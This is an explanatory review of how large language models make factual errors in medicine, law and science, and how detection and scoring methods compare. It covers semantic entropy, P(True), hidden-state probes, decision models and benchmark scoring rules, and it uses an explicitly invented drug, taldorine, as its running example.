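# Model factuality in medicine, law and science: internal signals compared with retrieval and tools

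## What are the two approaches, and what kinds of factual error must they catch?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its factuality is the extent to which the statements it writes are true. Its false statements are about as fluent as its true ones, which matters more as professionals come to rely on these models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. Researchers and companies have tried two broad ways of keeping the answers true. One relies on the model alone, and the other gives the model documents, a search engine or other tools and asks it to answer from them.

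### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. This process stores a great many facts in the weights, as *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) points out for medicine. The knowledge stored in the weights is called *parametric knowledge*, though some researchers call it latent knowledge.

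When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), which is why the same question can get two different answers. Answering this way, without looking anything up, is usually called *closed-book* answering, and models still fail to answer many questions correctly with it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and science. The best model in autumn 2026 answered 68% correctly on the revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

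*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains the alternative with a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US school segregation case. A closed-book model must answer from its weights alone. That is probably enough for a famous case, but the training text may have contained almost nothing about an obscure one, and the model can produce a realistic but wrong year. With *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program looks the case up in a legal database and places the record in the prompt, the text that the model receives, before the model answers. Tools work similarly. The model writes a search query or a calculation, outside software runs it, and the result is added to the prompt as text.

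Retrieval changes what the model reads but not its weights, so the retrieved text can contradict the model's parametric knowledge. This is called a *knowledge conflict*. Vladika and colleagues note that models sometimes disregard up-to-date retrieved text and rely instead on what they learned in training.

A *retrieval-grounded approach* gives the model documents, search results or tool outputs and asks it to answer from them. A *self-contained approach* uses no outside source at answer time. Some self-contained methods change how developers train the model or how software picks its tokens. Others use an *internal signal*, a measurement taken from the model itself. This can be the probability of its tokens, the agreement between its repeated answers (the basis of semantic entropy), or its hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token).

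A signal is useful only if it separates wrong answers from right ones. The common measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% probability are right. Calibration describes many answers taken together and does not guarantee anything about a single answer. When the signal suggests that an answer is wrong, the system can *abstain* by declining to answer or passing the question to a person.

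A model's accuracy on one kind of factual task does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on questions from memory, questions with a search tool, and long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 63% on each. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 74.8% with search, but only 36.2% when it had to keep to a document. These gaps do not measure how much search helps, because each test has its own questions, and the memory questions were selected to be hard for other models.

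### The errors

A *confabulation* is a false answer that changes arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again. For example, a model might date an obscure ruling to 1951, then 1963, then 1948. The definition comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by an Oxford machine learning group. The post separates confabulations from other errors because different kinds of error may well have different mechanisms. Asking the same question several times is an obvious way to catch a confabulation.

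That does not work for a *consistent error*, a false answer that the model repeats with high confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, give a strict test. Take the model's greedy answer *r*, then sample *k* more answers to the same question. If *r* is wrong and

*r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*ₖ ≡ *r*,

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as", the error is consistent. They used *k* = 15, so a single dissenting sample was enough to move an error out of this class. On a set of science questions they compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the pattern holds for today's much larger models, which nobody should take for granted, then scale mostly removes the errors that repeated questioning would have exposed anyway.

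A model can give a confident wrong answer even when its weights hold the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found models that answered a question correctly every time under a direct prompt, then answered it wrongly, sometimes with high certainty, when the surrounding prompt changed. It also tested steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations to push it toward factual output. Steering cut errors by as much as 22% where the model held the fact, but by less than 8% where it did not. Correcting errors of the second kind generally requires an outside source.

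*Outdated knowledge* was once true. Vladika and colleagues collected medical reviews from Cochrane, which weighs all the available evidence on a clinical question and revises its reviews as new studies appear. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, its verdict had changed on 512. A 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children; by 2019 the reviewers thought that the antibiotics may help a little. A model trained mostly on text about the earlier review can therefore be out of date even though it learned its source correctly. Such errors can also be persuasive. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outdated recommendation can come with evidence that was valid by the standards of its time.

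The next two errors concern *attribution*, which means linking a statement to a source that is said to support it. An *invented source* does not exist, so anyone who looks up the citation will find nothing. In the best-known case, which Johnston recounts in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

A *misgrounded* statement cites a real source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that correctly describes the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. In a real exchange, they asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real opinion written by another judge. Checking that the cited case exists does not catch this kind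 of error. The reader has to read and understand the case, then compare it with the claim.

An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed. In a test built on real requests from general physicians to specialists, Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in AI recommendations. Models can omit important information even when they are given the right document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of updated guidelines, and a common failure was still dropping a critical qualifier, such as which patients the advice applies to. Checking an answer sentence by sentence can miss an omission, because every sentence may be true.

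These categories overlap. For example, if a model applies an overruled legal test in all fifteen samples and each time cites a real case on another subject, its claim is an example of outdated knowledge, consistent error and misgrounding.

### True, or supported by the text

Whether a statement is true and whether the supplied text supports it are separate questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. If the model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the passage. If it answers "221B Baker Street", the passage fully supports the answer, but the answer is false as a statement about the real London.

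Liu and colleagues build their definition of hallucination around this ambiguity. The evaluator must first choose a reference world *W*, which determines what is true (a document, a database, the actual world), and a policy *P* for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A function *T*(*x*, *c*) then labels each claim *c* in the answer to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is labelled false. The remark about a fictional character is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but a good answer if the real world does.

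For the retrieval-grounded approach, this means that keeping the model to its documents ensures its claims are supported, but those claims are true only as far as the documents are right, current and applicable. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. The tool had relied on a real case that described the test and had not itself been overruled. Legal answers can also be hard to check because, as *Caveat Lector* (2024) observes, a question needing legal interpretation may have no single undisputed answer.

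### Why hallucination rates do not compare

The word "hallucination" covers all of this, and its meaning varies between studies. According to Liu and colleagues, it was first used in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, which can include accurate facts, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes. Vectara still measures departures from supplied documents on its leaderboard, which it describes in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Simhi and colleagues count any answer that differs from the reference answer, while Magesh and colleagues count any response that is incorrect or misgrounded. LexisNexis, the maker of Lexis+ AI, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues conclude that this could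 be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, separates hallucination from low factuality. According to the summary in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), it counts a closed-book answer as a hallucination if the knowledge the model should have seen in training does not support it. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is not hallucinating.

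Studies that agree on what an error is may still count errors differently. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the percentage of individual claims that were incorrect and the percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These were 12.7% and 22.0% for o3, and 12.9% and 20.6% for GPT-4o, so o3 did very slightly better on the first measure but worse on the second.

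Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 40 right and 15 wrong and declines the other 45 has a rate of 25%, although it gave more wrong answers. The rate is a useful measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is easily mistaken for the chance that an answer is false.

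### High stakes, and an example

Medicine, law and science are high-stakes settings because errors can do serious harm, the reader often cannot spot them, and someone must answer for the result. A wrong dose can injure a patient, a bad citation can damage a client's case, and a false finding can misdirect later research. Better models do not necessarily make errors easier to spot. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make physicians more likely to accept the remaining errors unchecked, while developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Courts have also held lawyers responsible for how they use AI. Schwartz faced sanctions for his brief, and by May 2024, according to Magesh and colleagues, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

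The running example is an invented drug, taldorine. When developers trained the model, the maximum daily dose was 40 mg, and every leaflet, textbook and web page in the training text gave that figure. After training, the regulator lowered the maximum to 20 mg and the manufacturer issued a new leaflet. The model's weights have not changed since, and both leaflets are online. A doctor now asks the model for the maximum daily dose of taldorine, and the correct answer is 20 mg. Changes like this are ordinary. Of the 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines that Zeng and colleagues collected, 152 changed a dose or a schedule.

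## How can a model's own signals reveal an unreliable answer?

The signals a hospital or law firm can use depend on how much access it has to the model. Commercial interfaces always return the text, and some also return the probability of each token. Hidden states normally stay on the vendor's computers, so reading them requires either the vendor's help or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calls a detection method black-box if it needs only sampled text and grey-box if it also needs output probabilities.

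| Signal | What it reads | Works through a commercial interface? | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | Yes | One short reply |
| Agreement between samples | Text | Yes | Several more answers, then comparisons |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | If the vendor returns them | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | If the vendor returns them | One short reply |
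| Semantic entropy | Text, with or without token probabilities | Yes, in its simpler version | Five to ten answers, then comparisons |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Only if the vendor runs it | Almost none after training |

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is *stated confidence*, which any chatbot can give. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the model answers a question and then, in a second turn, reports the probability that its answer is correct. However, the model predicts this number as it does any other text, so the number is not necessarily calibrated.

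*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) shows how weakly a model's stated confidence can track its accuracy. It tested an AI agent on life-science tasks under ten conditions that varied the information available to the agent. Accuracy differed by 63 percentage points between the best and worst conditions, but average stated confidence differed by only 12. In one experiment, the researchers planted a line that gave an answer. The agent scored 96% when the line was right 95% of the time, and 48% when the line was unrelated to the right answer. In both cases, it followed the line in nearly every task and stated similar confidence.

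The agent was overconfident in other conditions but underconfident when given only a name and no evidence, where it was right 84% of the time and stated 72% confidence on average. These figures are averages over whole conditions, so stated confidence might still help to rank the answers within one condition. But users have no good reason to read "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right.

### Asking the same question again

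A second black-box method is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues give a medical example in their 2024 *Nature* paper. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. Either answer looks plausible alone, and only repeating the question shows that the last letter is unreliable.

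Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call this variation *answer instability* and measure it on the final answer only. That suits questions with a short answer. It suits longer answers less well, because a paragraph about a drug may contain a dozen claims, and two good paragraphs may cover different ones.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul et al., 2023) checks longer text one sentence at a time. The model writes its main answer, then several more answers to the same prompt. For each sentence of the main answer, a language model judges whether each of the other answers supports it, and the program averages the judgements. A sentence scores well if all the other answers support it and badly if they contradict it, for example if the main answer dates a drug's approval to 2009 but the others give 2004, 2011 and 2013. The drawback is that the method takes many calls to a model.

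*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a comparison that takes less computation, called the "semantic module". It counts how often each word occurs across all the answers, shares counts between words with very similar meanings, and treats rare words as suspicious. Since it ignores word order, it can't distinguish "A inhibits B" from "B inhibits A", which would be a serious weakness in pharmacology.

### Token probabilities and P(True)

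Token probabilities come with the answer, so they require no extra generation. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(*s* | *x*) = *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

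The main problem with judging an answer by its probability is that a model can say the same thing in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability, so each can look improbable even if the model never gives another city. A high average probability per token can also hide a doubtful "40" in "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg", because most of the tokens are predictable grammar.

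If a vendor does not return probabilities, a user can run the finished answer through a separate open-weight model and read the probabilities there. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may differ in knowledge or style.

*P(True)*, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model judge its own answer and uses the probability of its verdict as a score. In the version in *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), the prompt gives the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", with the options A) Yes and B) No. The score is the probability of "Yes". For example, GPT-4.1 correctly answered that California produces the most peaches of any US state,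 then gave "Yes" a probability of 1.00. Because the prompt covers four qualities at once, a low score does not necessarily mean that the answer is false.

A related signal, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", comes from asking the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* computes both signals with the options in both orders and averages the results to reduce the effect of any preference for one letter. It also warns that neither number is a probability of being correct until someone recalibrates it. To do that, a developer collects questions with known answers and checks how often the model is right at each score. If answers that score 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the system should report 0.7 for them.

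### Semantic entropy, step by step

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, whatever their wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and the 2024 *Nature* paper developed and tested it more thoroughly. Computing it takes four steps.

1. Sample *N* answers to the same question. The *Nature* paper uses ten, though OATML's accompanying post says that about five is plenty.
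2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true too. A general language model can judge this, as can a smaller model trained specifically to recognise entailment. The program takes the answers one by one and puts each into an existing group or starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. The simpler, discrete version uses the share of the samples that fall in the group, so it needs only text. The full version adds up the token probabilities of the group's answers.
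4. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum runs over the groups.

Two answers must entail each other to be grouped together, because a vague answer follows from many precise ones. "A low dose" follows from both "5 mg" and "10 mg", so a one-way test could put these incompatible doses in the same group.

Suppose that a doctor asks for the starting dose of taldorine in severe kidney disease, which the training text barely mentioned. Of ten samples, five say 5 mg, three say 10 mg and two say 2.5 mg, in various wordings. The three groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

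*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. With ten samples, entropy can range from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. A score of 1.03 does not translate directly into a chance of error, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which the system abstains or looks up the leaflet, preferably by testing the system on questions with known answers. If the doctor asks for the maximum daily dose instead, all ten samples will probably give 40 mg and the entropy will be 0, even though the answer is out of date.

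OATML tested the method on five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP). The models answered in single sentences and without any supporting passages. There were six of them, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC for spotting wrong answers was:

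| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled alternatives and a few solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, which ignores shared meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression, a probe trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method is not designed to catch, so the method probably does better on confabulations alone. But all six models are old, and P(True) improved as the models grew, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current ones.

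The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. It made the opposite error on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent. OATML recommends checking the groups on real examples before using the method in a product. In medicine, that would mean deciding whether "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg a day" count as the same answer.

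For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The researchers then computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim and averaged it over the questions. This discrete version of semantic entropy detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

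The main disadvantage is that sampling and comparing answers takes, by OATML's estimate, roughly ten times as much computation as answering once. Most later work has tried to reduce this computation or make the scores more specific. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy and needs 41% fewer samples on average to match the performance of earlier estimates.

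*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* describes a version that groups answers with similar embeddings instead of using the entailment test. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. Sentences that differ only in a number can have very similar embeddings, so this version needs careful testing before it is used for doses.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy to a single claim. The method draws 25 samples, labels each one as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither, and computes the entropy over the three labels. The entropy is zero if all 25 samples contradict the claim, just as it is if they all entail it, so a system that uses this method should also check which label is most common.

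### Reading the hidden states

Each layer of a model has its own hidden state for every token. A *linear probe* is a small formula that turns one of these states, often thousands of numbers long, into a probability. To train one to detect errors, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer as right or wrong. They then fit the formula

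*p*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)),

where **h** is the hidden state, **w** contains one weight for each of its numbers and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. After that, applying the probe takes a trivial amount of computation compared with writing the answer.

An accuracy probe like this needs correct answers to its training questions, which can be expensive to collect. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead, which requires no correct answers. For each question, they saved the hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the entropy scores into high and low and trained the probe to predict which group a question belonged to. The ten samples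 are needed only for training, and afterward the probe reads a single generation. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could use it to decide whether to answer.

There is some evidence that these probes detect the model's uncertainty and not just a type of question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained without such passages. The results on BioASQ are less convincing because many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, and a probe can score well just by recognising these questions.

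Probes often get worse in new domains. Accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes did about equally well on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but on unfamiliar datasets semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Sampling still beat both, but took about ten times as much computation. OATML's embedding regression also got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which topics a model is bad at in one dataset, which is of little use in another, while uncertainty is a property of the model itself.

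A model's confidence can reflect how consistent its answers are rather than whether they are correct. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' real accuracy. In other domains, they followed how concentrated the models' answers were on one option. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,149 trivia questions that a model got wrong in all 16 samples. A trained confidence score was higher when the wrong answers agreed with one another, although the correlation was modest (0.24).

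The part of these signals that transfers best therefore measures the model's uncertainty. This helps detect confabulations, but developers should not expect a probe trained on trivia to detect a confident mistake about drug doses.

### Decision models

In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a model that accepts text but returns only numbers. TypeSafe calls it a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, while Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers *decision model*. Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI soon released similar products, listed in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026). By October a community index tracked more than 170 of these models, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026).

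*SO-Arena* (2026) defines the input as a state *s* (the information supplied), a question *q* and a list *C* of permitted outcomes. The model returns a probability for each outcome, and these add up to 1. For taldorine, the state could be the current leaflet, the question "What is the maximum daily dose?" and the outcomes 10 mg, 20 mg, 40 mg and "not stated". A good decision model would give most of the probability to 20 mg. Jev can also place a text on a scale of two to ten levels or give the probability that a statement is true.

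TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but it says it trains the model to give probabilities that match real outcomes. An ordinary language model can produce the same kind of output. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave each option a one-token code such as A or B, ran an open-weight model once, and read the probability that each code would be the next token. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. This is essentially P(True) with more options. Jev beat the larger of their two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, on 27 of 37 datasets.

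Decision models provide a probability through a commercial interface at very little cost. Deußer and colleagues sent one such model, Jev, 346,009 requests for less than $10. However, someone has to list the possible answers in advance. A decision model can't write an explanation or propose a dose that is not on the list, so it is often more useful for checking what another model has written. On a set of tests of whether a document supports a claim, Jev's balanced accuracy averaged 78.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It ranged from 59.8% on one source of claims to 90.6% on another.

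Jev's probabilities are often well calibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), Jev's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.9 in both English and Portuguese. Even among answers with a confidence of at least 0.97, 5 of 862 were wrong in English and 6 of 819 in Portuguese.

The number labelled "confidence" needs care, because it is not the probability of the chosen answer and vendors calculate it differently. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives TypeSafe's formula for a question with *n* options:

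confidence = (*p*ₘₐₓ − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*),

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that four other decision models return one minus the entropy of the options, divided by its maximum, ln *n*. Take three options with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. TypeSafe's formula gives a confidence of about 0.84, and the entropy formula gives 0.63. A hospital that set a threshold of 0.8 would accept the answer from one product and reject the same answer, with the same probabilities, from another.

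Thresholds also have to suit the task. Deußer and colleagues used Jev to find potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service, and counted a clause as unfair if its probability was above 0.5. The F₁ score, which combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses that Jev flags, was 0.50. Using separate examples to choose a threshold for each type of clause raised the score to 0.75. Saha has noticed that people often leave the threshold at 0.5 without checking it. Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, because calibration holds only for particular data and conditions of use, as *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) explains.

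Giving a model an explicit option not to answer does not reliably help. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) added an option to hand the question to a stronger model and told Jev to choose it when unsure. Jev chose it for 1.6% of items from real tasks, including only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong. For most of the open-weight models in the same study, a threshold on the confidence score worked better than the hand-off option. The wording or the task may matter a great deal, because Jev abstained far more often when Demir offered it "none of the listed holdings" on legal questions.

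A model can also be highly confident in an answer that did not come from the supplied text. Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink audited Jev in 2026 and found, as Demir reports, that its confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. High confidence may be reasonable in such cases if the model's weights hold the right answer, since Jev does well on science questions that come without a passage. But a lawyer checking whether a judgment supports a claim could mistake an answer from the model's memory for one based on the judgment.

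Confidence is a less reliable warning of error when the supplied text is out of date. *What Can't Jev Decide?* tested 11 models on questions about synthetic event logs. Confidence was useful for detecting the models' own mistakes, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.93, but the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.66 when the error came from an outdated summary in the input. For seven of the models it was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. A decision model that receives taldorine's old leaflet could likewise give 40 mg a probability close to 1.

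## Can training or decoding make a model more factual without outside sources?

The signals in the previous section leave the model as it is, but developers can also change how they train a model or how software turns its computations into tokens. Much of the recent work on training responds to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that ordinary training produces false statements even when all the training text is true, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

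### Why accurate training text still leads to errors

The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of plausible valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Half the items in the judging test come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. They prove that

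error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false. Miscalibration, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their real share of text. Both subtracted terms are usually small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, for example, and the standard training objective pushes *δ* toward zero. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

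For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This bound uses an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays encountered afterward are probably missing from the sample. A model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text.

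The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* draws the same conclusion for language models, since they can abstain. The bound also does not explain every error. Models are notorious for inventing references, although they should rarely do so, because publications usually appear on several web pages and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues treat such cases separately, as errors that occur because a model represents some kinds of information poorly.

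For medicine and law, the bigger limitation is how this work defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the underlying 2024 framework, by Kalai and Vempala, treats whatever the source documents contain as fact, with no separate notion of truth. The later proof assumes error-free text, though its authors expect errors in the text to make the problem worse. Taldorine's old maximum of 40 mg appeared in every leaflet, so counting facts that appear only once would miss it.

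### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, should remove many of these errors, but developers select models partly by their scores on benchmarks that favor guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below an answer containing factual errors. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

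The updated argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives a striking example. Two OpenAI models answered the 4,326 factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA, first as written and then with an instruction always to guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
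| GPT-5-mini, as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini ranked first on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its share of right answers rose by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers rose by 56, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

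The same researchers tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, with Gemini 3 Pro's dropping from 71% to 61%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the remedy out. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in commercial models results from that incentive.

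### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when *p* > *t*.

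A wrong answer loses no points when the threshold *t* is 0, as in most benchmarks. It loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. With a 9-point penalty, an answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. The expected score falls to 0 at 90% and −1 at 80%. A lawyer who risks sanctions for a false citation would want a high threshold.

The rule works only if the probability is calibrated. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on 100 questions but gets only 70 right. With *t* = 0.9, it answers them all, for an expected score of about 50 points, but actually scores 70 − 30 × 9 = −200. Declining every question would have scored 0. Underconfidence also lowers the score. If the model reports 85% confidence on questions it would get right 95% of the time, it abstains and gives up an average of half a point on each.

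Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but post-training can make them less calibrated, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Even a model that is well calibrated across many questions can be consistently and confidently wrong about a particular fact. If it is almost certain that taldorine's maximum dose is 40 mg, and that is wrong, it will answer under the rule and lose 9 points.

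### Whether models follow the rule

When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, worse than the zero a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

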